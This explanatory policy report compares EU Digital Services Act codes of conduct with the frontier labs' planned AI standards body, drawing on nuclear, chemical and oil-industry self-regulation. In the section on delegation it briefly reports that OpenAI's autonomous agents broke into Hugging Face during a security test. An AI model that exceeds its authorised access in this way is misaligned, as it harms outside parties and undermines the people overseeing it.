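# Industry self-regulation in AI: codes of conduct under the EU Digital Services Act and the frontier labs' planned standards body

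## What self-regulation and co-regulation are

In self-regulation, companies set and police the rules for their own conduct, and no public body can enforce those rules. In co-regulation, companies help write or check detailed rules under a law that a public authority enforces. Under direct state regulation, a legislature or agency writes the rules, and officials check compliance and punish violations. Most real arrangements fall somewhere between these types, and people use the names loosely.

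The film rating system in the United States is a familiar example of self-regulation. The studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Association, runs the system, which assigns ratings such as PG and R. The studios started it in 1968, partly to keep government censors away. No federal law requires a studio to submit a film, and no federal agency can fine a cinema for letting a twelve-year-old into an R-rated film alone.

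Television advertising in Britain is co-regulated. An industry committee writes the code, and the Advertising Standards Authority, which is funded by a levy on advertising, rules on viewers' complaints. Ofcom, the state's communications regulator, approves the code and can fine a broadcaster that keeps showing an advertisement after a ruling against it. By contrast, the state regulates restaurant hygiene directly. It writes the rules and sends an inspector, who can have the kitchen closed. Restaurant owners may lobby over the rules, but they have no say in whether a particular kitchen passes.

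Whether a scheme is self-regulation or co-regulation depends on who can enforce it, so a government can take a close interest in a scheme without making it co-regulation. At the end of September 2026, six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to a four-point safety commitment after a meeting with President Trump. It covers internal controls, outside audits and review by a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody announced a means of enforcing it. In December the companies accepted deadlines, including 31 December for hiring an outside auditor. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the pledges remain voluntary,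 so the scheme is still self-regulation.

Co-regulation can also be labelled self-regulation. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that sets rules for its members and can discipline them. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokers. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, so on the definitions above FINRA is part of a co-regulatory system.

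Direct regulation of advanced AI exists in the United States mainly as draft legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in December 2026 that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. Some legislators would therefore give private bodies part of the checking even under proposals close to direct regulation.

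### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, search engines and other intermediaries, meaning services that carry or host what other people post. Its duties grow with a service's size and role. The strictest tier holds the designated services: platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, has formally placed there. (In the text of the law they are "very large online platforms" and "very large online search engines".)

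Article 34 requires a designated service to assess systemic risks in the way it works. A systemic risk is a broad harm, such as harm to elections or to minors, as opposed to a single illegal post. Article 35 requires the service to reduce these risks through "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures" and lists measures it may consider.

Those words leave a lot open. If a video platform's recommendation system keeps showing dieting videos to fourteen-year-olds, the platform has to recognise the risk and act on it, but "reasonable" does not specify how far its engineers should change the recommendations, or which figures would prove that the change worked. A code of conduct can supply that detail. In the DSA, a code of conduct is a voluntary set of commitments recognised under Articles 45 to 47. The Commission may invite designated services, smaller providers, public authorities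 and civil society groups to draw one up, with specific measures and a regular reporting framework. It encourages and facilitates the work but leaves the drafting to others. Industry developed the codes on hate speech and disinformation with the Commission's encouragement before the DSA existed, and they came under it afterwards.

*Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a policy brief from the Berlin think tank Interface, defines co-regulation as a regime outside the state in which the regulator negotiates rules with those who must follow them. The DSA fits this definition only in part, because legislators set the duties, which are not negotiable, and companies only help decide how to meet them. Signing a code also does not create a presumption of conformity, a legal rule that treats anyone who follows a given standard as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise.

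Article 37 requires every designated service to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. If the company has signed a code, the auditors check its commitments under the code along with its legal obligations. A company that does not sign must still show that it deals with the risk by other means. Interface therefore doubts that "voluntary" is quite the right word, although under the law's preamble, companies are free to decide whether to take part.

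### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The second case is a standards body that three frontier labs, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were still planning when the press reported on it. Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on such a body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details come from a weaker source, the unnamed "people familiar with the matter" in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They said the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

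Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's standards would cover testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The fullest public account of the plan, by 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that SAFA would also work out how the labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made. Many of those promises are in the labs' safety frameworks. Each lab currently writes and publishes its own framework, stating which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The common standards would be voluntary, according to *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞.

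The labs modeled their standards body on FINRA but left out the public supervisor, though this had not been their first choice. In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). This would have been co-regulation because a public authority would have backed it. Stan reported that the idea stalled because a draft executive order won too little support inside the administration, while 李 attributed the failure to open opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. Both may be true. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against the labs' own standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

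The reported design may still change. In October, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, expected the White House's new AI task force to give the companies implicit approval for a self-regulatory organisation, and then to consider whether the government needed formal powers over it. No such powers existed when he wrote his Council on Foreign Relations article, *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*.

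### Why AI makes delegation tempting

Judging whether an AI model is dangerous is harder for an official than inspecting a kitchen is for a hygiene inspector, who can see most of what matters by walking in. The AI company holds the model and the results of its own tests, and employs most of the people who understand them. Trump made a version of this argument when he defended the September commitment: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

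Governments have some expertise of their own. Britain's AI Security Institute has spent three years testing frontier models, often in partnership with the companies that develop them. But it is a technical body, and its staff wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they were not seeking to impose requirements on developers. The institute depends on the companies' goodwill for access. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, or hear of an incident, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's.

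Limited public resources and the pace of change also make self-regulation tempting. 李 reported that some members of the SAFA working group think the US Commerce Department's testing centre may lack the resources for the growing amount of testing that frontier models need. Interface argues that fixed rules are often too static for online platforms, whose products keep changing. That argument applies at least as well to AI models.

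All of this is a good reason to involve the companies in regulation, but a weaker reason to let them regulate themselves without outside oversight, because a company that holds test results can also withhold them. In the summer of 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open AI models and code. According to Duball, the New York Times later reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model security months earlier and that the company had ignored them. The evidence was in internal emails, so no regulator could have acted on it.

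Expertise in machine learning is also not enough to decide what the rules should protect or which concerns matter most. Nguyen expects the labs, left to themselves, to measure whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and how well people can control it. Security officials would probably ask instead whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would probably ask whether it leaks personal data. The Commons committee wanted decisions about such priorities to rest with a government that answers to Parliament.

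The committee was asking for public accountability, meaning a duty to explain one's conduct to a public forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A lab that publishes a long safety report has explained its conduct, but it is not accountable to anyone outside the lab unless a public forum can question it and act on its answers.

### Six questions for any regime

These different arrangements can be compared by asking who writes the rules, who is bound by them, who checks compliance, who punishes violations, who pays, and who can challenge the result. Who pays matters because an auditor who depends on a client's fee has a reason to go easy on the client. A challenge might come from a company that thinks a penalty is unfair or from an outsider who thinks a company was treated too leniently, but many private schemes only let the company appeal. For example, a film-maker who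 dislikes an R rating can appeal, but a parent who thinks a PG rating is too lenient cannot.

| | Digital Services Act | SAFA, as reported by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | EU legislators write the duties; companies and other participants write the codes | SAFA, which the three labs are setting up; its leadership is undecided |
| Who is bound? | Intermediaries by law, with the strictest duties for designated services; codes cover only those that sign | Labs that choose to take part; membership is undecided, and Meta and many open-model developers would probably be outside at first |
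| Who checks? | Independent auditors every year, as well as the Commission and national regulators | Outside auditors with SAFA's certification; whether SAFA would run tests itself is undecided |
| Who punishes? | For designated services, chiefly the Commission, which can open proceedings and impose fines | Undecided; no public authority has a role |
| Who pays? | Designated services pay for their own audits | Not reported; on FINRA's model, the industry |
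| Who can challenge the result? | Companies can go to the EU courts; users can complain to national regulators | Not reported |

The row on payment shows the smallest difference. A designated service pays its auditor, and a lab would probably pay too, directly or through SAFA. When auditors find fault with a designated service, the company has a month to act on their recommendations and report back to the Commission, which can fine it for breaking the law. But nobody has yet said who would receive a critical report from a SAFA-certified auditor, or what the recipient could do about it.

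## Deciding whether an industry should write its own rules

In the EU, legislators decided whether the industry should write its own rules, while the labs behind SAFA decided for themselves after the federal plan stalled. The arguments about self-regulation are much older than AI. Chemical makers, oil drillers, investment banks and nuclear utilities have all regulated themselves at some point, and researchers have measured the results in a few cases.

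### What an industry can offer

In AI, as in older industries, the case for delegation begins with scarce expertise. Governments can rarely match what companies pay their experts, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The American nuclear industry's private inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), avoids this problem by paying what the industry pays. In 2010 INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, which utilities funded according to how many reactors each owned. Taxpayers got an extra set of inspectors for free, but the utilities' chief executives dominated the board that approved the budget.

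Hiring from the industry can create conflicts of interest, since an inspector may hold shares in her former employer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a proposal for private bodies to oversee the labs, suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping recent lab employees off the boards, and legally capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. These measures would probably help, but they would also shrink the pool of experts, and access to experts was the reason for delegating.

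Private bodies can move fast. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant happened in March 1979, and the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by December. In offshore drilling, the US government did not require companies to run a complete safety management system until September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion and almost two decades after Britain had taken that approach. But government delay is a poor argument for letting companies write the rules when they helped cause it, and the US delay was partly due to the oil industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, which had spent years opposing the requirement.

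Industry codes can also cross borders without a treaty. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's health, safety and environmental programme, began in Canada in 1985 and had spread to 53 countries by the time of the oil spill report, but its content varied considerably between them. According to *Voluntary Codes*, a study of private governance, chemical companies in many countries could belong to the national association without joining the programme. The frontier labs' safety policies already apply worldwide. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this as a drawback as well, because the labs choose the scope themselves and a country with different priorities has no say.

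### What can go wrong

An industry that writes its own rules has a reason to write easy ones. The American Petroleum Institute wrote technical standards for drilling while lobbying for drilling companies, and the Interior Department adopted many of those standards as federal regulations. Industry officials told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. Federal rules had no meaningful requirements for testing the cement that seals a well. Halliburton, a contractor on the rig, used cement that had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both.

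Arguably, the trouble came from giving two jobs to one organisation, and an industry can separate them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), for example, does not lobby. Wallace (2011), a nuclear executive, described it as "not an advocate" in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, though this is the industry's own account. Separating the jobs removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves a subtler one, because the people who run the plants still approve the inspectors' budget.

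Private rules can also take the place of public ones. When political opposition blocked regulation of the toxic ash from American coal plants, the utilities offered a voluntary action plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Similarly, in 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The banks badly underestimated what a fall in house prices would do to them, and four years later the commission's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

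Defenders of the ash plan could fairly say that the opposition came first, so the choice was between a voluntary plan and nothing. That holds only for as long as the opposition would have lasted without the plan, and nobody can know how long that was. A better reply is that a government can ask for regulation and industry standards at once, as the presidential commission on Three Mile Island did. It wanted the regulator to set strict standards and the industry to set and police its own.

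Rivals have a different worry, that the largest labs will write tests which customers and insurers then insist on. A company with a tenth of the staff may be unable to afford the tests even if its model is harmless, leaving the large labs with fewer competitors. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, so waiving the tests to protect competition would sacrifice safety. A scheme should be judged by whether its burden depends on the danger of the model or the size of the company, and the labs that write the tests are badly placed to assess that impartially. A scheme can also err by letting everyone in, as the chemical industry found.

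Finally, an association of competitors is a weak enforcer because it depends on members' fees, and antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. Some scholars think formal penalties matter less than this suggests. They argue that executives dislike embarrassment in front of their peers, that regular meetings spread good methods, and that after some years a code can change what managers regard as normal. Researchers have tested this view.

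### Three labs and a shared reputation

Free-riding means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose three labs agree on a safety standard, and complying costs each lab 10. Each lab that complies makes the public trust AI a little more. Because the public does not distinguish carefully between labs, this added trust is worth 6 to each of the three, including any that cheat.

| Other labs that comply | Payoff to a lab that complies | Payoff to a lab that defects |
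|---|---|---|
| Two | 18 − 10 = 8 | 12 |
| One | 12 − 10 = 2 | 6 |
| None | 6 − 10 = −4 | 0 |

If all three labs comply, each ends up with 8, while a lone defector gets 12. In every row, a lab does better by 4 if it defects, because complying costs it 10 and it receives only 6 of the benefit. If all three defect for this reason, each ends up with 0. A penalty above 4 makes complying the better choice, provided that defectors always get caught. If auditors catch only half of all defections, the penalty has to exceed 8, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 40.

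A further problem for a voluntary body is that a lab facing a penalty of 40 can resign. The body cannot impose a penalty larger than what the lab would lose by leaving, and in this example the lab would lose nothing, since members and outsiders benefit equally from the trust. Nash observed that companies can enjoy many of the benefits of American trade associations' work without joining. So a private body needs to offer something that only members get.

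There are two good replies. The first is that the labs face this choice again every year. If the other two labs would stop complying for good after any defection, a lab that cheats gets 12 once and nothing afterwards, while a lab that complies gets 8 every year. Complying is then the better choice as long as the lab values each year's payoff at more than a third of the previous year's. Most companies are more patient than that. But the threat works only if the other labs notice the cheating, and there may be no sign that a lab skipped a safety test until something goes wrong.

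The other reply comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a member with enough at stake will provide a common good even if no one else contributes. If a lab's own compliance brought it 11 instead of 6, it would comply whatever the others did. A very large lab might be in that position, though the other two could still free-ride on its efforts.

Real labs may have more to lose than the example suggests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole AI industry. It predicts that labs will still take far too little care, because competition is fierce and the careless lab bears only part of the damage. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes two related problems, adverse selection, in which the worst performers join a scheme to benefit from its reputation, and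 moral hazard, in which members sign up and then skimp on the work.

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

The American version of Responsible Care is a good test of whether peer pressure can replace penalties, because it had hardly any penalties in the 1990s. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched it in 1989, five years after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

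Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes set out what companies had to organise but not how much pollution they had to cut, so a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year, the chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so.

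King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the programme's members with the rest of the industry. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports that American law requires from factories, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect from its size and line of business.

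Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, much as Olson would have predicted. Dirty companies were also more likely to join. This is consistent with adverse selection, but dirty companies may also join because they have the most to learn.

King and Lenox found that the programme's members cleaned up slightly more slowly than other companies, when they should have cleaned up faster if the programme had worked. The gap was 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies differed, was about 0.4. Without any adjustment, there was almost no relation between membership and improvement. The gap appears once the comparison accounts for the members having started out dirtier, because dirty companies usually improve faster than clean ones.

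Non-members cut their emissions at a yearly rate about 11 percentage points higher from 1990 on than before, while the members' rate rose by about 2 points. One explanation the researchers offer is that the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it.

It would be rash to conclude that Responsible Care made its members worse. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though this test could learn only from companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. And emissions are only part of what the codes cover. The safer conclusion is that, on the measure the public cared most about, six years of meetings and peer pressure produced no visible benefit for the companies that took part. (The oil spill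 commission took a kinder view, citing an analysis that credited the programme's success to pressure from leading companies' executives. The emissions data give that view little support.)

The programme has since changed. In 2002 the industry responded to the study by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had credited the research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The results from the 1990s are therefore evidence about a code without outside checks, and perhaps of little use for judging the programme today.

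### The nuclear inspectorate

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the strongest example in favour of self-regulation, and Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* makes that case at book length. The title refers to the utilities' motive for regulating themselves, which was that an accident at the country's worst-run plant could ruin the owner of its best-run one. After Three Mile Island, by Wallace's count, utilities abandoned 100 planned plants and the industry went 32 years without a new licence.

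INPO inspects every American nuclear site about every two years. Each team has around 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. Each inspection takes five to six weeks, including two at the plant. INPO then grades the site from 1 to 5, where 1 is the best and 5 triggers a shutdown.

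Once a year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out every grade. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a period when there were 26 of these executives and 10 to 15% of the sites had a 3 or a 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. INPO has never relied on embarrassment alone. The utilities' mutual insurer can read the grades and charges well-run plants less. No utility had ever left INPO, and the insurer would probably withdraw cover from one that did, which makes leaving very expensive in the terms of the three-lab example.

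INPO also has a public regulator behind it. In December 1984, its inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the response did not satisfy it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan for restarting, an industry panel convened by INPO criticized it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. The episode made INPO's reputation, although years of private pressure had failed to fix the plant before the NRC stepped in.

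Unplanned automatic shutdowns at nuclear plants fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995, according to industry figures reported in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). INPO was not solely responsible for this improvement. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell described how the NRC also stepped up its inspections after the accident, which led in the late 1980s to shutdowns lasting several years at plants it considered unsafe.

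Later gains may have another cause. Davis and Wolfram's NBER paper, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, links the industry's deregulation and consolidation to a 10-percentage-point rise in operating efficiency, mainly through fewer days of outage. Operating efficiency measures output, though, and a plant can run for more days without being safer.

Every utility with a reactor belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry. There is good evidence that the combination of INPO, an insurer and a stern regulator worked, but nobody knows how INPO would have done without the other two. The partnership has lasted, and the NRC prepared its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) together with INPO.

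### When companies keep the promise

A company can promise to regulate itself and then do very little. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when such promises change behaviour. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had formally committed to self-regulate. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

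The finding about threats can be reconciled with the three-lab example, in which only a penalty holds the agreement together, if every company faces routine enforcement and the promise comes on top of it. A company that signs under threat of prosecution may want little more than to avoid being prosecuted. The study was not a controlled experiment, and the companies that signed under threat may have differed in other ways. Still, companies with poor records were the least likely to keep their voluntary promises, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to reform bad companies this way. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be a useful tool but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

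### Do the conditions hold for frontier labs?

King wrote in the Tuck School of Business article that effective programmes tend to have an outside threat that disciplines members, an impartial check on compliance, and a forum where members can revise the rules. The nuclear case adds three more features: a small group of companies, little competition between them, and something valuable that a member loses by leaving.

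Like the nuclear utilities, frontier labs are few, and a serious accident at one would hurt the rest. But utilities in the 1980s hardly competed, because regulation limited competition and households could not switch to another company's reactor. A business that loses confidence in one lab can move to a rival within days. The rival therefore gains customers from the same accident that damages its own reputation, so it has less reason to help a careless competitor improve. Competition also makes labs reluctant to lend their best engineers to inspect one another's models, the way utilities lend theirs to inspect one another's reactors.

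Impartial checking is possible but has no settled form yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates how well four kinds of governance could support various technical controls on AI models in use, and ranks pure industry self-regulation last. Self-regulation is the only one that blocks any of the controls outright, and it blocks three because each needs a trusted third party to vouch for the result. The rating assumes there is no independent certifier, and the paper allows that accredited laboratories or independent auditors could raise it. SAFA's planned auditors might count as independent, depending on who chooses them and who can dismiss them.

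Auditors also need something to measure. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law made factories report their emissions in a common format, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no equivalent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that each lab interprets its own results under its own safety framework, though it also credits the labs with investing more in safety than any law required and with sometimes delaying or restricting a model after their own tests. An outsider would have no common figures to show whether members of SAFA had improved faster than other labs.

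The labs have also not announced anything like the nuclear insurer's hold over its members. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes creating such a hold by requiring labs to carry insurance, which would put the insurer at the centre of the industry's self-regulation. A lab that left the private body would lose its cover, and it could not legally operate without it. But a legislature would have to impose the requirement, which would make the arrangement co-regulation.

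The last factor is the public regulator. When *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* appeared in April 2026, no institution could force a frontier lab to change, delay or withdraw a model. That changed in the EU in August, when the Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The United States, where the three labs behind SAFA are based, still has no federal AI regulator comparable to the NRC. INPO developed alongside the NRC, which could already close a plant, but SAFA would have to work without such a regulator at first. If Congress later proposed to create one, the labs could cite SAFA as a reason to wait.

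## Writing a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act

The EU set the duties and penalties in law first, then left companies room to fill in the detail, whereas SAFA's founders are starting without a law behind them. Articles 45 to 47 of the *Digital Services Act* (2022) set out the process for creating a code of conduct. The code is voluntary, but a designated service that ignores it takes a legal risk.

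### From invitation to assessment

Article 45(1) gives the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services the task of encouraging codes. The Board brings together the national regulators that enforce the DSA, and the Commission chairs it without a vote. Under Article 45(2), the Commission may invite companies to help draw up a code when a significant systemic risk emerges at several designated services. Griffin (2024), in *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, calls this paragraph largely redundant because the Commission can already encourage a code on any subject. She also expects companies to find such an invitation hard to refuse.

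The DSA set a timetable for codes on two subjects, advertising transparency (Article 46) and access for people with disabilities (Article 47). The Commission had to encourage these codes, with target dates of 18 February 2025 for developing them and 18 August 2025 for applying them. The advertising code was to add detail to existing duties, while the accessibility code was to address a subject on which the DSA imposes hardly any. Griffin suspects that legislators in a hurry found codes convenient because codes let them promise action on a subject and postpone the argument over its rules.

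Companies and other participants then write the text. The Commission can still tell them what it wants, as it did in 2021 with detailed guidance on strengthening the disinformation code. The Commission says the signatories wrote the resulting 2022 code themselves. It says it did not endorse the code, but that the code met its expectations. According to Griffin, the participants generally understood that the Commission would not accept a text that did not meet those expectations.

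Under Article 45(3), the Commission and the Board must aim to ensure that a code states its objectives, contains key performance indicators (figures that show whether signatories are meeting the objectives) and takes account of the interests of all parties, "in particular citizens". They must also aim to have participants report regularly on their measures and the results, with lighter demands on smaller companies. Because the duty is only to "aim to ensure" this, a code with weak indicators breaks no law, and the remedy is an unfavourable assessment.

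Articles 46 and 47 do not repeat the requirement for indicators, and the yearly independent audit does not cover accessibility codes. Griffin sees no good reason for either gap. She warns of "bluewashing", in which a company takes credit for joining a scheme and then does little.

Finally, the Commission and the Board assess the code under Article 45(4). The European Commission's *Commission Opinion of 20.1.2025 on the assessment of the Code of conduct* (2025), which concerns illegal hate speech, applies four tests:

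- The code contributes to the proper application of the DSA and respects other EU law, especially on competition and personal data.
- It clearly sets out its objectives.
- It contains indicators to measure them.
- It takes due account of the interests of all parties.

The European Board for Digital Services separately found that the hate speech code met all four. The signatories had asked for an assessment in June 2024, so the Commission took about seven months to complete it.

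The disinformation code went through faster. Its signatories asked for it to be integrated into the DSA framework in October 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, and the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services endorsed it on 13 February 2025. The text was the same one that companies and others had signed in June 2022, four months before the EU adopted the DSA, except for technical amendments and small changes to the preamble. The endorsement therefore changed the legal setting of the commitments but did not make them stricter.

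After the assessment, the Commission and the Board must monitor whether the code achieves its objectives and publish their conclusions. If signatories systematically fail to comply, the strongest response Article 45 provides is that the two bodies "may invite" them to take the necessary action.

### From a vague duty to a number

A code of conduct can add detail to the DSA, which gives no figure for how far a service must reduce the risk of disinformation. The Code of Conduct on Disinformation contains 43 commitments and 128 measures. Companies must describe how they carry these out and report numbers, which the code calls service level indicators.

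In Commitment 14, signatories promise policies against manipulative behaviour, such as fake accounts and impersonation. For each EU country, they report how many cases they found and what they did about them. They also report the content's views before and after they acted and, where they can calculate it, its share of all views on the service.

Suppose a video platform finds 400 fake accounts posting videos that give a false date for an election in Slovakia, and removes them all. The videos had 1.9 million views before the removal, and copies had another 100,000 afterwards. All videos on the platform had 4 billion views in Slovakia over the same six months.

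| What the platform reports | Result | What a regulator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found and action taken | 400 accounts found, 400 removed | The platform acted on everything it found |
| Views before and after action | 1.9 million before, 100,000 after | It acted late, after 95% of the views |
| Share of all views | 0.05% | The campaign was small compared with the whole service |

A company that could choose its own statistic would publish the first row. The code calls for all three, which together are much less flattering. But they cover only the accounts that the platform found, and a false polling date can do damage even with a tiny share of all views if it reaches voters it could mislead close to the election.

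Under Commitment 18, companies agree to design their services so that disinformation is less likely to go viral. They estimate how much a change, such as one to the recommendation system, reduced views of disinformation, and show as far as possible that the change caused the reduction. Under Commitment 21, they report how often users saw fact-checks compared with the original falsehoods. If a false post is shown 500,000 times and its fact-check 20,000 times, the ratio is 0.04. Designated services report every six months on a shared template, so a regulator can compare a service with its rivals or with its own earlier results.

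These three commitments specify what a company must count but set no target. A platform with a ratio of 0.04 and one with a ratio of 0.9 both meet the reporting requirement. A company may also replace the ratio with another measure if it explains why that measure suits its service better. For the yearly audit, each company gives the auditors the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the signatories expect these to differ between services.

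The hate speech code does set a target for signatories, which is to review at least half of the notices they receive from appointed monitoring organisations within 24 hours. Compliance can be measured without deciding what "effective" means. But half is a modest share, and the target covers only the speed of review, so a platform could meet it while making poor decisions. Indicators make it harder to present trivial savings as progress, as chemical companies could under Responsible Care, but only a demanding target would prevent this.

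### How much force a voluntary code has

A company does not break the law merely by breaking a commitment under a code. The code gets its force from other parts of the DSA, which include recitals as well as the articles that create duties and powers. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, and they help courts and regulators interpret the articles but create no duties.

| Provision | What it adds |
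|---|---|
| Article 35(1)(h) | Lists cooperation with other services through a code as one possible way to reduce a systemic risk |
| Article 37(1)(b) | Brings commitments under a code into the yearly independent audit |
| Article 41(3)(f) | Makes the company's own compliance officers monitor those commitments |
| Article 75(2) | Allows a company that has broken the law to offer participation in a code as part of the remedy |
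| Recital 103 | Keeps codes voluntary, but calls the largest platforms' participation important "in certain circumstances" |
| Recital 104 | Explains what following a code, or refusing to, may mean for a company's compliance |

Under Recital 104, following a code may count as an appropriate measure against a risk, but doing so "should not in itself presume compliance with this Regulation". The European Commission therefore does not have to rebut a presumption of compliance before examining whether a company's measures work. A platform could carry out every commitment in the disinformation code and still break Article 35, for instance because its recommendation system creates a risk that the drafters did not foresee. The Commission calls the code a "relevant benchmark" for compliance, which is consistent with the recital because a benchmark helps to judge a company without deciding the case.

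Under the recital, if a platform or search engine refuses the Commission's invitation without a proper explanation, the Commission may take the refusal into account, "where relevant", when it decides whether the company has broken the DSA. Refusing is therefore not an offence in itself, and the warning does not apply to a company that gives a proper explanation. The recital refers to invitations to take part in the "application" of a code, whereas Article 45(2) covers invitations to help draw one up. On a strict reading, the warning does not apply to a company that stays away from the drafting but later applies the code.

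Some accounts describe a stricter requirement than the Act contains. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* states that a platform outside a code must show that its own measures are "equally or more effective". The organisation has signed the disinformation code. Article 35 requires effective measures but does not compare them with those in a code. The difference may be small in practice if the Commission judges measures against the code, but a company could reasonably contest the stricter version in court.

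A code is hardest for a company to treat as optional after the company has broken the law. Once the Commission finds that a designated service has breached one of its special duties, the company must submit an action plan to fix the breach. The plan may include a promise to join a code, and the Commission takes this into account when deciding whether the plan is good enough. If the plan fails, the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments and start a procedure to disable access to the service.

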